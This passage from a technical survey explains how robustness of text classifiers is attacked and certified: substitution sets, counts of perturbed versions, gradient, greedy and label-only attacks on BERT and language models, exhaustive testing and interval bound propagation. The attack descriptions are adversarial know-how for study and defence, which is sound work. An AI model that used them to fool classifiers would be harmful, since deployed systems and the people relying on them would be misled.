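Researchers call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. Yang and colleagues criticize verification in embedding space for the same reason, since a classifier that fails there may still be robust to every real substitution. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also calculate with regions, but they build them to enclose the vectors of the permitted words or characters. Their certificates therefore always cover the intended texts, whereas an ε alone is not tied to any list of words.

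### Where substitution sets come from

The formulas take S(x, i) as given, so researchers have to decide which words are similar enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, they automate this.

One approach takes synonyms from a reference list such as WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms, or PPDB, a large database of paraphrases. Huang and colleagues take synonym pairs from PPDB and filter them with software that identifies parts of speech, so that a verb, for instance, does not replace a noun. The remaining pairs include "provides" and "gives", but also "loudly" and "aloud", which turns "fails loudly" into "fails aloud". Yang and colleagues use HowNet, which describes each word by smaller units of meaning called sememes. They rank the resulting candidates by embedding similarity and keep the top five for each position.

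Another approach takes a word's nearest neighbours among embedding vectors. Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms because they reflect the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" both appear before "film" and after "really", so their vectors can lie close together. Counter-fitting (Mrkšić and others, 2016) corrects for this by adjusting existing vectors with word pairs from PPDB and WordNet, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart.

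Jia and colleagues take a word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space, provided they also lie within a maximum distance. Ye and colleagues instead accept every word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8, after further processing of the vectors. A similarity threshold is symmetric, so if "amusing" is a permitted substitute for "funny", then "funny" is one for "amusing". The eight-neighbour rule may not be symmetric, because an isolated word's nearest neighbours can include a word in a crowded part of the space that has eight closer neighbours of its own.

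The vectors that define the substitution sets can differ from those the classifier uses. Jia and colleagues build their sets with counter-fitted vectors, while their classifiers start from a standard collection called GloVe. Two words can therefore be close in the vectors that define the sets but far apart in those the classifier uses.

Neighbour lists ignore context. "Film" can mean a movie or a thin layer, and a substitute that suits one sense is wrong for the other. Jia and colleagues therefore add a filter based on a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is. They take the word with six words on either side, try the candidate in its place, and accept it only if

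log P(altered passage) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

With natural logarithms, the replacement may make the passage at most about 148 times less probable. They apply this filter only when testing and use the full neighbour lists during training, so that the classifier learns to withstand a wider range of substitutions than the test requires.

The counter-fitted space used by Jia and colleagues has 50,000 words. Words outside it have no neighbours, so the attacker may not replace them. A classifier could therefore earn certificates by basing its decisions on these words, such as rare names, and ignoring the rest. Jia and colleagues consider this a valid way to score well but not genuine robustness, so for IMDB they delete all words outside the vocabulary from each review before classifying it.

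#### Why the sets depend on the original sentence

Jia and colleagues took most of their rules from an earlier attack by Alzantot and others (2018), with an important change. The earlier attack replaced one word at a time and then worked out the permitted substitutes afresh from the altered text. A word could change more than once. It might go from "funny" to "odd", from "odd" to "strange" and from "strange" to "disturbing", with each step looking acceptable compared with the one before. (The chain is invented, but Jia and colleagues give this kind of drift in meaning as one reason for their change.)

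The old procedure also made the perturbation set hard to describe. Replacing one word changed the context the language model used to evaluate neighbouring words, which could allow some later substitutions and rule out others. Whether an attacker could reach a given text therefore depended on the order of the changes. Listing the set would have required following every possible sequence of changes and rerunning the language model at each step.

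Jia and colleagues instead compute every S(x, i) once, from the original sentence, and allow at most one replacement per position, so the order of replacements no longer matters. To check whether a text belongs to the set, one looks up each word in the list for its position. Because the positions are independent, the set is also easy to count and practical to handle in a proof.

The simplification can let nonsensical text into the set. The language model evaluates each substitute only among the original neighbouring words, so two replacements that each read well alone can produce nonsense together.

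### Counting the versions

Suppose a five-word text has substitution sets of sizes 1, 3, 4, 1 and 5, each including the original word. Without a budget, the text has 1 × 3 × 4 × 1 × 5 = 60 versions. The count under a budget depends on the three positions that can change, which offer two, three and four alternatives besides the original word.

| Words changed | Calculation | Texts | Running total |
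|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the original | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 4) | 26 | 36 |
| 3 | 2 × 3 × 4 | 24 | 60 |

A budget of one therefore gives 10 texts and a budget of two gives 36. A budget of three includes every possible combination of substitutions, because only three of the five words have substitutes.

The saving is small here, but it becomes enormous for longer texts. The twenty-word review with five forms for each word has 95 trillion versions. With a budget of two it has 1 + (20 × 4) + (190 × 16) = 3,121, where 190 is the number of ways to choose two words out of twenty. Yang and colleagues give a general upper limit. If m positions can change and the largest substitution set has v words, a budget of r allows at most

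C(m, r) × vʳ

versions, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions from m. For a fixed r, this grows only as a power of the text's length. Without a budget, every additional replaceable word multiplies the total.

Single-character edits need more care because different edits can produce the same text. One example is a ten-character string over a 27-symbol alphabet, such as the 26 letters and a space.

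- **Replacements.** Each of the ten characters can become any of 26 others, which gives 260 strings.
- **Insertions.** There are eleven places to insert one of 27 symbols, which makes 297 insertions. Adding a second "n" before or after the "n" in "fine" gives the same result, however, and one such duplicate occurs for each of the ten characters. This leaves 287 strings.
- **Deletions.** Removing one character gives up to ten strings. There are fewer if the string contains a double letter, since deleting either copy has the same effect.

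The total is 260 + 287 + 10 = 557, not counting the original. Replacements and insertions each make up about half, and deletions add very little.

### Published set sizes

Huang and colleagues report the largest perturbation set for any test text in their experiments. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report the largest set for a single edit of any kind.

| Test texts and permitted change | Up to 1 change | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
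|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, keyboard neighbours | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, keyboard neighbours | 722 | 260,282 | not given |
| SST-2, any character edit | 33,742 | not given | not given |
| AG News, any character edit | 85,686 | not given | not given |

The keyboard figures reveal the exact rule behind them. A sentence with 205 changeable letters and one alternative for each has 1 + 205 = 206 versions with at most one typo. There are 20,910 ways to choose two letters, which brings the total to 21,116, and the 1,414,910 ways to choose three bring it to 1,436,026. These are precisely the published numbers. The same rule accounts for the 2,951 altered versions of "you 've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters: 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951. (That count leaves out the original sentence.)

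A keyboard rule that allows more neighbouring keys would give much larger sets. If each of those 26 letters had four neighbours instead of one, the sentence would have 171,704 altered versions with up to three typos. Robust accuracy against "keyboard typos" therefore depends heavily on how many neighbours the researchers allow.

Moving from keyboard neighbours to arbitrary edits increases the maximum set size for film-review sentences from 206 to 33,742, a factor of about 160. As in the ten-character example, replacements alone make up roughly half of the larger set, so allowing any symbol as a replacement already multiplies the size by about 80. Adding insertions and deletions then only doubles it. The two papers may have measured different sentences, but that could hardly explain a factor this large.

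Without a budget, the number of versions is far larger. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ versions for an IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Each of their substitution sets has at most nine words (the original and eight neighbours), so a review with as few as 33 replaceable words can reach 10³¹ versions. A computer that classified a billion versions per second would need about 300 trillion years to check that many.

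A larger set makes a certificate stronger, all else being equal, but set size is a poor way to compare different kinds of change. The 10³¹ versions of a typical review made by synonym substitution contain no misspellings unless the vocabulary includes some. A certificate that covers all of them therefore does not rule out a failure on a misspelling such as "fumny".

### Why synonyms cannot form classes

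We might avoid this counting by giving interchangeable words, such as "funny" and "amusing", the same embedding. The classifier would then receive the same input for either word, so we would know without a proof that its label stays the same. To cover the whole language, we would sort the vocabulary into classes of synonyms and give each class one embedding.

This works only if synonymy is an equivalence relation. Such a relation must be transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Word similarity is not transitive, because each word in a chain can be close in meaning to the next while the first and last words are far apart.

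Jia and colleagues tested the idea on their neighbour lists. They put each word in the same class as its neighbours, the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that treated these as one word would lose most of the information it needs. Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours, so the classes gave them no protection. Only about 6,500 words, 13 per cent of the vocabulary, fell into classes of a useful size.

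Raising the similarity threshold would break some of the chains and reduce the angle each link can span, but it would not limit the number of links, so a chain could still connect dissimilar words. Ye and colleagues use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between two vectors. Two words joined by two such links can be 74 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.28. With three links, the angle can reach 111 degrees, which makes the similarity negative.

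Ye and colleagues' certificate covers only substitutions of direct synonyms. They use chains of synonyms in their randomised smoothing, drawing the random replacements from the 100 most similar words that chains can reach.

Spelling errors also link words in chains. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the typo "aet" could come from either "at" or "abet". The typo "abot" is one edit away from both "abet" and "about". If words that share a possible typo must go in the same class, "at" and "about" end up together, although they share no typo.

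Jones and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such classes still performed surprisingly well. They also tried a compromise that keeps frequent words such as "at" and "about" in separate classes and assigns each ambiguous typo to the most frequent word it could have come from. Some typos of the rare word "abet" are then put in a different class from "abet" itself, so the classifier's label may change. To compute robust accuracy, they check every combination of classes that the permitted typos can produce. This is feasible because most words, typos included, fall into only one or two classes.

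## Searching for counterexamples and testing every variant

An attack starts from a correctly classified text and tries allowed edits until the label changes or the search reaches its limit, which is often a number of queries. A query is one run of the classifier on one version of the text.

### How the searches choose their changes

A gradient-guided search uses the classifier's own arithmetic. The gradient tells us how fast the margin rises or falls as each number in a word's embedding changes. If a word has embedding w and gradient g, replacing it with a word whose embedding is w′ changes the margin by roughly

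g · (w′ − w)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. In the toy classifier, g is (2/3, −1) for every word. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" moves the vector by (−0.6, 0), so the estimated change in the margin is −0.4. Replacing "film" with "movie" moves it by (−0.3, 0.3), which gives −0.5. Both estimates are exact, because the toy classifier does nothing but average and add. In a real network the gradient is reliable only for small movements, and swapping a letter or a word can be a large one.

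*Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits HotFlip (2018) with introducing this approach for changes to characters and words. HotFlip can rank every possible replacement from a single gradient calculation, but it needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company's customers rarely have.

A greedy search can work with only the classifier's scores. TextFooler, an attack from 2020, estimates how much each word matters to the score and then replaces words in that order until the label changes. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy methods fix one replacement, move to the next position and never reconsider. Suppose a review has a margin of 0.7, three possible swaps and a budget of two. Swap A alone lowers the margin to 0.3, while B or C alone lowers it only to 0.5. Adding B or C to A gives 0.1, but B and C together give −0.1, which changes the label. A greedy search takes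 A first, so it never tries B and C together. This cannot happen in the toy classifier, where each swap lowers the margin by a fixed amount, but it can happen in any network where the effect of one word depends on the others.

A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. It favours those with the lowest margins, combines words from two of them into a new text, adds a random replacement and repeats. In the example, a text with swap B and a text with swap C could produce one with both. Maintaining the population takes many queries, and Guo and colleagues note that the search can still get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

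The LBA method needs only the classifier's predicted label, which is all that many commercial services return. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then repeatedly proposes a different synonym at one of the altered positions. It is more likely to accept a proposal if the text stays close to the original and if replacing the word at that position has often changed the label before. It can return to any of these positions, so an early choice doesn't rule out later combinations.

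### Why a failed search proves nothing

Yang and colleagues ran three searches on the same classifiers with the same substitution sets, so any difference in success came from the search. One test used BERT and 956 correctly classified sentences from MR, a collection of short film reviews. TextFooler changed BERT's label for 323 sentences while replacing less than a quarter of the words. A particle-swarm search, in which many candidate texts move towards the best ones found so far, succeeded on 580.

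Yang and colleagues' own search found counterexamples for 621 sentences. It keeps several promising altered texts at each step instead of one, and it looks ahead to find the position where another replacement would do the most damage. At least 298 of the sentences that survived TextFooler therefore had a counterexample that the rules allowed. Anyone who ran only TextFooler would have reported that 66 per cent of the sentences withstood attack, when the true share was at most 35 per cent.

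### Attack and exhaustive testing on the same classifiers

Comparing attacks shows that one is weaker than another, but not how many failures the best one misses. For that we need the true answer, which Huang and colleagues obtained by running their classifiers on every allowed version of each test text. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks, which process a text through short windows of neighbouring characters or words. They compared the exhaustive results with HotFlip's for three ways of training:

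- Normal training uses only the original texts.
- Training with random changes adds a randomly altered version of each text.
- Adversarial training runs HotFlip during training and adds the altered text it finds.

The last three columns give percentages of test texts classified correctly.

| Texts and changes allowed | Training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
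| | random changes | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| | adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | random changes | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| | adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | random changes | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| | adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

In the third row, the HotFlip attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 79.0 to 74.9 per cent, but exhaustive testing put its robust accuracy at 25.8 per cent. About two thirds of the sentences that survived HotFlip had a misspelling that fooled the model but that HotFlip missed.

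Adversarial training did help, raising robust accuracy from 10.3 to 25.8 per cent. But accuracy under attack rose by 38 points, more than twice as much. The likely reason is that the same attack served for training and for testing, so the classifier learned to withstand the changes that HotFlip tends to choose. (A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained specifically for verification scored 73.1 per cent on the exhaustive test.)

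One of the missed failures is in the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", which the classifier labelled negative. Changing "seen" to "sern" made the label positive. HotFlip could make up to three typos but did not change the label. The sentence has only 26 versions with exactly one typo under this keyboard rule, so trying them one by one would have found the failure. The gradient probably gave a poor estimate of the effect of such a large jump between two letters. In another sentence, changing "your" to "tour" turned a positive label negative, although the words "that sure is funny" were intact.

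With synonyms, the attack and the exhaustive test give similar results, partly because there are far fewer versions to search. The adversarially trained classifier scored 76.8 per cent under the attack and 74.6 per cent under the exhaustive test. On the SST sentence with the most typo versions, a greedy search that tries every possible next change at each step would make 612 queries for a set of 1,436,026 versions, or 0.04 per cent. It would cover about 0.6 per cent of the largest set for AG News and nearly 3 per cent for SST synonyms. The gaps between the two tests in the table shrink in the same order, from 24–49 points to 4–10 and then 1–2.

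The size of the perturbation set cannot fully explain the gap. Adversarial training widened the gap for typos in SST and narrowed it for typos in AG News, although neither perturbation set had changed. The gap measured for one classifier therefore cannot be used to estimate how much to subtract from another classifier's attack score.

Huang and colleagues also tested larger budgets. For synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off as the budget grew, while exhaustive testing kept finding new failures. A flat curve may only mean that the attack can't find the failures that remain.

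### Where exhaustive testing stops

Exhaustive testing is sound and complete, and it works for any classifier that we can run. It also produces a list of every variant with its label, which someone else can easily check by running the classifier again. Yang and colleagues point out that when a more complicated verifier reports no failures, we may wonder whether the verifier has a bug.

The number of queries limits exhaustive testing. Huang and colleagues could test every version only up to three typos or five synonyms for SST, and two typos for AG News. Under their keyboard rule, the largest set for SST grows from 1.4 million versions with three typos to about 73 million with four, and the largest for AG News grows from 260,282 with two typos to about 62 million with three. The practical limit in their experiments was therefore between 1.4 million and about 62 million versions of the longest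 text.

Allowing one more typo in the longest SST sentence adds about 50 versions for every version already tested, so a computer 50 times as fast can handle only one more typo in the same time. Yang and colleagues save some time by first testing the positions where the gradient is steepest, so that the program soon finds a failure if there is one and can stop. This saves no time on a robust text, because proving robustness requires testing every version.

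### Bracketing the safe radius of one text

When there are too many variants to test them all, an attack and exhaustive testing of small changes can still narrow down a text's maximum robustness radius, the largest number of replaced words it withstands. If an attack succeeds with five replaced words, the radius is at most four. If exhaustive testing finds no failure with up to two, the radius is at least two. The range narrows if a better attack succeeds with fewer replacements or if more computation allows exhaustive testing to rule out failures with three.

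For the upper limit, Yang and colleagues used the search described above, which looks for the fewest replacements that change the label. It changed BERT's label on 89.9 per cent of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, replacing 4.5 of 215 words on average. For the lower limit, they tested every combination of synonyms in 200 texts, with at most five synonyms for each word. The table gives the share of texts for which BERT withstood every combination.

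| Texts | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |

Proving that an IMDB review withstood any one replacement took 3 seconds on average, compared with about 4 minutes for two replacements and an hour and 47 minutes for three. When up to three replacements could make the classifier fail, finding a failure took 8 seconds.

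The same researchers estimated what share of a text's versions BERT classifies correctly when up to a quarter of the words may change. For an estimate within ε of the true share, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to draw

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

versions at random. They chose ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 4,800 versions, and drew 5,000. For 90.7 per cent of IMDB reviews, BERT was right on more than nine tenths of the versions by this estimate. Most reviews were thus easy to break on purpose and hard to break by chance.

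*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) computes both limits in one program. The program first tests every one-word replacement. If none changes the label, it finds an upper limit by applying the most damaging replacements one after another until the label changes, then restoring any original words it can without changing the label back. It then tests every combination of two replacements, and so on. A user can stop it at any time and keep the limits found so far. For one Yelp review, the limits were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 in the third. Sun and Ruan define the radius as the smallest number of replacements that changes the label, so their figure is one higher than Yang and colleagues' for the same text. For the toy review "very funny film", it is two rather than one.

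In a test on 1,000 texts, BERT classified almost 900 correctly, and the limits met for more than 850 of these by the second round. Sun and Ruan present this as evidence of fast convergence. It also shows a weakness in BERT, because the limits meet only once some replacement has changed the label. For nearly all these texts, replacing one or two words was enough to change it.

That seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that BERT withstood every two-word combination on 60 per cent of MR sentences and 74 per cent of IMDB reviews. But the two studies used different rules. Sun and Ruan allowed up to 50 synonyms per word for MR and 20 for the other collections, while Yang and colleagues allowed five. Sun and Ruan also limited IMDB, Yelp and AG News texts to 50 words. More synonyms give an attacker more options, and a shorter text contains less evidence for the correct label.

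Those limits on length and synonyms were needed to keep the computation manageable. If each word of a 50-word text had 20 synonyms, the text would have 490,000 versions with exactly two replacements and about 157 million with three. Sun and Ruan acknowledge that longer texts leave a wider range between the lower and upper limits.

#### A radius measured in embedding space

A program cannot check every vector near a word one by one, so a radius measured as a distance between embeddings needs a different lower bound. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, looked for the distance from a text to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes.

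The upper limit comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. The first level of the tree holds versions of the text with one word replaced, the second holds versions with two, and so on. The program tries replacements along different branches and concentrates on those that reduce the classifier's confidence most. It draws replacements from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and discards those that don't fit the grammar. The distance to any version that changes the classifier's decision is an upper limit.

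The lower limit comes from adapted versions of two existing verifiers: CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent networks, which process words in sequence. Both verifiers bound each layer's output between two linear functions and carry these bounds through to the scores. The lower limit is the largest distance at which these bounds guarantee that the correct label still has the highest score.

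The two limits were far apart. La Malfa and colleagues express them as fractions of the embedding space's diameter, the largest distance between any two vectors in it. For single-word replacements with standard 50-number embeddings, the lower limit averaged 0.007 on SST and the upper limit averaged 0.646, about 90 times as large. On IMDB, the averages were 0.018 and 0.951.

Part of this gap comes from the averaging, because the researchers entered the full diameter for any word where the search found no successful replacement, which raises the average. The lower limit also has to hold for vectors that belong to no word, and any looseness in the linear functions lowers it further. We learn little about a typical word from limits this far apart.

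Some individual results were much stronger. With an embedding of ten numbers per word, the lower limit for certain words in an IMDB review exceeded the diameter, so replacing any one of them with any other word could not change the label. The average lower limit on SST fell from 0.278 with five numbers per word to 0.002 with a hundred. Embeddings of five or ten numbers per word are unusual in practice, and these results give no comparable assurance for larger ones.

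### Current language models used as classifiers

The attack scores above are mostly for BERT and older networks, so they don't measure the robustness of today's language models. Exhaustive testing is harder for large language models because each query takes far more computation, so the closest recent evidence comes from attacks.

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two fairly small models that anyone can download. The models served as zero-shot classifiers, which means they received instructions but no training on the particular task. The attack selects up to five words at random and tries synonyms from a counter-fitted embedding space. A change counts as successful only if the altered text scores at least 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

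The search doesn't need access to the model's internal scores. It prompts the model for its guesses and then for its confidence in them, on a scale from "lowest" to "highest", and keeps any replacement that lowers confidence in the correct label. The table compares this attack with three others by the percentage of texts classified correctly. Self-Fool makes replacements without any guided search, while TextHoaxer and SSPAttack use only the predicted label.

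| Model and texts | Unaltered | Self-Fool | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 61.6 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AG News | 66.0 | not given | 48.7 | 52.5 | 40.8 |

On SST-2, Llama looks almost unaffected by the weakest attack but loses 18 points of accuracy under the strongest. Its robust accuracy under the confidence attack's rules is at most 72.7 per cent and could be much lower, because that attack made only about 22 queries per text on SST-2 and 43 on AG News. If the attack chose five words with four synonyms each, there would be 3,125 combinations, counting the original words. The search also skips every other set of five words. Formento and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when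 it was allowed more replacements and more synonyms.

In one published example, Llama labelled a review positive when it called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The label switched to negative when "blithely" replaced "refreshingly" and "heed" replaced "look". The altered sentence is hardly normal English, despite an automatic similarity score above 0.84.

Work from 2026 extends such attacks to more models. Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o, with a small number of queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops altered texts on other models, hoping they will also mislead the target. Its targets include Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, tested on AG News and Yelp. Against a BERT classifier with a defence called SHIELD, the attack succeeded on 97.9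 per cent of the IMDB texts it attempted, so a defence that stops some attacks may do little against another.

None of these models is among the strongest available in 2026, and larger models may do better or worse. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.4, which lost an average of 9 percentage points from random keyboard errors, and 15 in its "thinking" mode. Those tests used reasoning tasks and random errors, so they don't show how accurately GPT-5.4 classifies reviews or how it performs under a deliberate search for counterexamples.

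Exhaustive testing of models such as Llama is possible in principle when the perturbation set is small. Formento and colleagues' attack on Llama took about 24 hours for AG News, at 43 queries per text. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, an SST sentence has at most 5,136 versions with up to three words replaced by synonyms. Testing that many versions of each AG News text at the same speed would take roughly four months.

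## Proof by interval bounds for word and character replacement

A typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions under the synonym rule of Jia and colleagues, far too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation covers all of them in one calculation that takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, and in 2019 both Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues adapted it to text.

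The method replaces each number inside the network with an interval, a lower and an upper limit that hold for every allowed version of the text. It computes these intervals one layer at a time, starting at the embeddings. If the correct label scores highest for all values within the final intervals, no allowed version of the text can change the prediction.

### From a list of words to a box

Let φ(w) be the embedding of word w. For each position i in the text and each coordinate j of the embedding, the starting limits are

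lower limit ℓᵢⱼ = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ among the words w in S(x, i)

upper limit uᵢⱼ = the largest φ(w)ⱼ among the words w in S(x, i)

Together these limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the permitted words.

For example, a one-word text with two permitted substitutes might have the three word vectors (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.0) and (1.2, 0.5). The box then runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.0 to 0.5 in the second. If the classifier computes the score x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and labels the text positive when the score is above zero, the three words score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so it labels all three positive.

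The box also contains the point (0.8, 0.5), which scores 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2, although no permitted word has that vector. Among the permitted words, the second coordinate is large only when the first is large too, but the box bounds each coordinate separately. The lower bound on the score is therefore −0.2, and the verifier returns "unknown" for a text that is robust.

### Carrying the intervals through the network

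Most layers compute weighted sums of the form a · x + b, which mathematicians call affine. Such a sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Jia and colleagues write the resulting interval as a centre plus or minus a half-width:

centre = a · (ℓ + u)/2 + b

half-width = |a| · (u − ℓ)/2

Here |a| is the list of weights with their minus signs removed. In the three-word example, the centre is 1.0 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 and the half-width is (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. The interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, which agrees with the limit above.

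After the weighted sum, many networks apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the new interval. For example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.7 becomes 0 to 0.7. The same rule works for the S-shaped functions that other networks use.

Some networks also multiply two uncertain numbers. The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so it is enough to compute four products and keep the smallest and the largest. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, and the result lies between −4 and 8. Jia and colleagues derived this rule for text classifiers along with one for softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight of item c is

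exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The softmax weight for a score z_c is largest when z_c is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits, and smallest in the opposite case. With two scores that each lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The two upper limits add up to 1.46, although the weights always add up to one. Later layers use the separate intervals, so they allow for combinations of weights that cannot occur. Networks with attention rely heavily on softmax, and full transformers repeat it in every layer.

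Every rule gives an interval that contains all the values its inputs can produce. The first box contains every allowed word, so each later interval contains the true value for every allowed text. The method is therefore sound, but the three-word example shows that it is not complete.

### The limit on the margin

Finally, the verifier takes the lower limit of the correct label's score and subtracts the highest upper limit of any other label's score. The toy classifier from earlier illustrates the whole calculation, with "amusing" allowed to replace "funny" and "movie" to replace "film".

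| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First number of the average, a | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second number of the average, b | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Positive score, 2a − b | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Negative score, 2b + 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The margin is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. This limit is exact here because the worst corner of the box is a real text, "very amusing movie". If the rule allowed only "movie" for "film", the same steps would give a lower limit of 0.2, which is also exact, so the review would receive a certificate.

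Subtracting separate limits can underestimate the margin. Suppose the negative score were a. The positive score is at least 0.9 and the negative score is at most 0.9, which gives a margin of zero. But the first limit is reached when a is 0.6 and the second when a is 0.9, and a cannot be both at once. If we subtract the formulas before applying the limits, the margin is a − b, which is at least 0.3. The IMDB classifiers of Jia and colleagues avoid the problem because they compute a single score whose sign decides the label.

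### Why a box ignores the edit budget

A box gives each position its own range, independently of the others, so one of its corners represents a text in which every word has changed at once. This suits Jia and colleagues, who allow every word to change. Under an edit budget, the bounds are looser than necessary because they are the same whether the budget is one word or the whole text. With a budget of one, the toy classifier is robust on "very funny film", with a smallest margin of 0.2, but the box gives a lower bound of −0.2 and so cannot prove it.

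Huang and colleagues enclose the texts in a different shape, which they call a simplex. Write x₀ for the embeddings of the whole original text, strung together into one long vector, and p₁, …, p_M for the vectors of the M texts with exactly one replacement. For a budget of δ, the corners of the shape are x₀ itself and the points

zₘ = x₀ + δ (pₘ − x₀)

Each of these points lies in the same direction from the original as a single replacement, but δ times as far away. The enclosed region consists of all weighted averages of the corners.

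The region contains every text within the budget. If a text has r replacements at different positions, with r at most δ, its vector is x₀ plus r separate changes, because each replacement affects a different part of the long vector. Each change is 1/δ times the vector from x₀ to a stretched corner. The text's vector is therefore a weighted average that gives weight 1/δ to each of r stretched corners and the remaining 1 − r/δ to x₀.

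A weighted sum over such a region reaches its highest and lowest values at corners. The verifier therefore runs every corner through the first layer and keeps the smallest and largest value of each output. From the second layer on, it uses ordinary intervals. For the toy classifier, averaging and scoring together form one affine layer. With a budget of one, the corners are the original and the two single swaps. Their lowest positive score is 1.2 and their highest negative score is 1.1, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the verifier certifies the review. The three-word example also passes, because its corners are the three real words, whose lowest score is 0.2.

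Stretching can give a looser limit when the budget grows. At a budget of two, one corner moves "funny" twice the distance to "amusing", and the lower limit on the toy margin drops to −0.5. The plain box gives the true minimum of −0.2. Both limits are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the tighter one.

The number of corners doesn't depend on the budget. The SST sentence with the most typo versions has 205 changeable letters and therefore 206 corners. Testing every version of that sentence with up to three typos takes 1,436,026 runs of the full network, while computing the corners takes 206 passes through its first layer.

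### Training on the worst case

Huang and colleagues found that these limits are very loose for classifiers trained in the usual way. Both groups therefore changed the training. Ordinary training adjusts the network's constants to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The intervals supply a second loss, computed as if the correct label had its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Training then reduces a mixture:

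(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

The second term is an upper limit on the loss of any allowed version, so reducing it improves all the versions. It is calculated from the network's constants by ordinary arithmetic, so the usual training method can work out how to change each constant to lower it. Jia and colleagues gave the worst-case loss a final weight of 0.8 on IMDB, and Huang and colleagues used 0.75. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a round of this training took two to four times as long as a normal one.

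Training of this kind makes the classifier more robust. It also favours networks whose intervals stay narrow, so a proof succeeds more often when the classifier is robust. The certificate applies only to the finished classifier, so anyone who retrains it, even on the same reviews, has to run the verifier again.

Starting with the full worst case can make training go wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with each box shrunk to a point at the original word and enlarge it steadily to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy on a set of development reviews fell from 72.5 to 67.6 per cent for a convolutional network and from 68.8 to 46.6 for the simplest design. (Applying the full weight κ from the start did no harm by itself.)

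#### A layer that reshapes the word vectors

Jia and colleagues pass each word's GloVe vector through an additional trained layer and build the boxes from its outputs. The three-word example shows why the layer comes before the boxes. Suppose the layer computes x₁ − x₂ for each word. The results are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and subtracting 0.5 gives a score of at least 0.2, which is enough for a certificate. If the verifier builds the box first and then applies the layer, x₁ − x₂ can be as low as 0.3 and the score as low as −0.2, which is too low for a certificate.

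The verifier can delay forming the box in this way only while the network processes each word separately. Once a layer combines neighbouring words, computing its exact outputs would again require going through combinations of substitutes.

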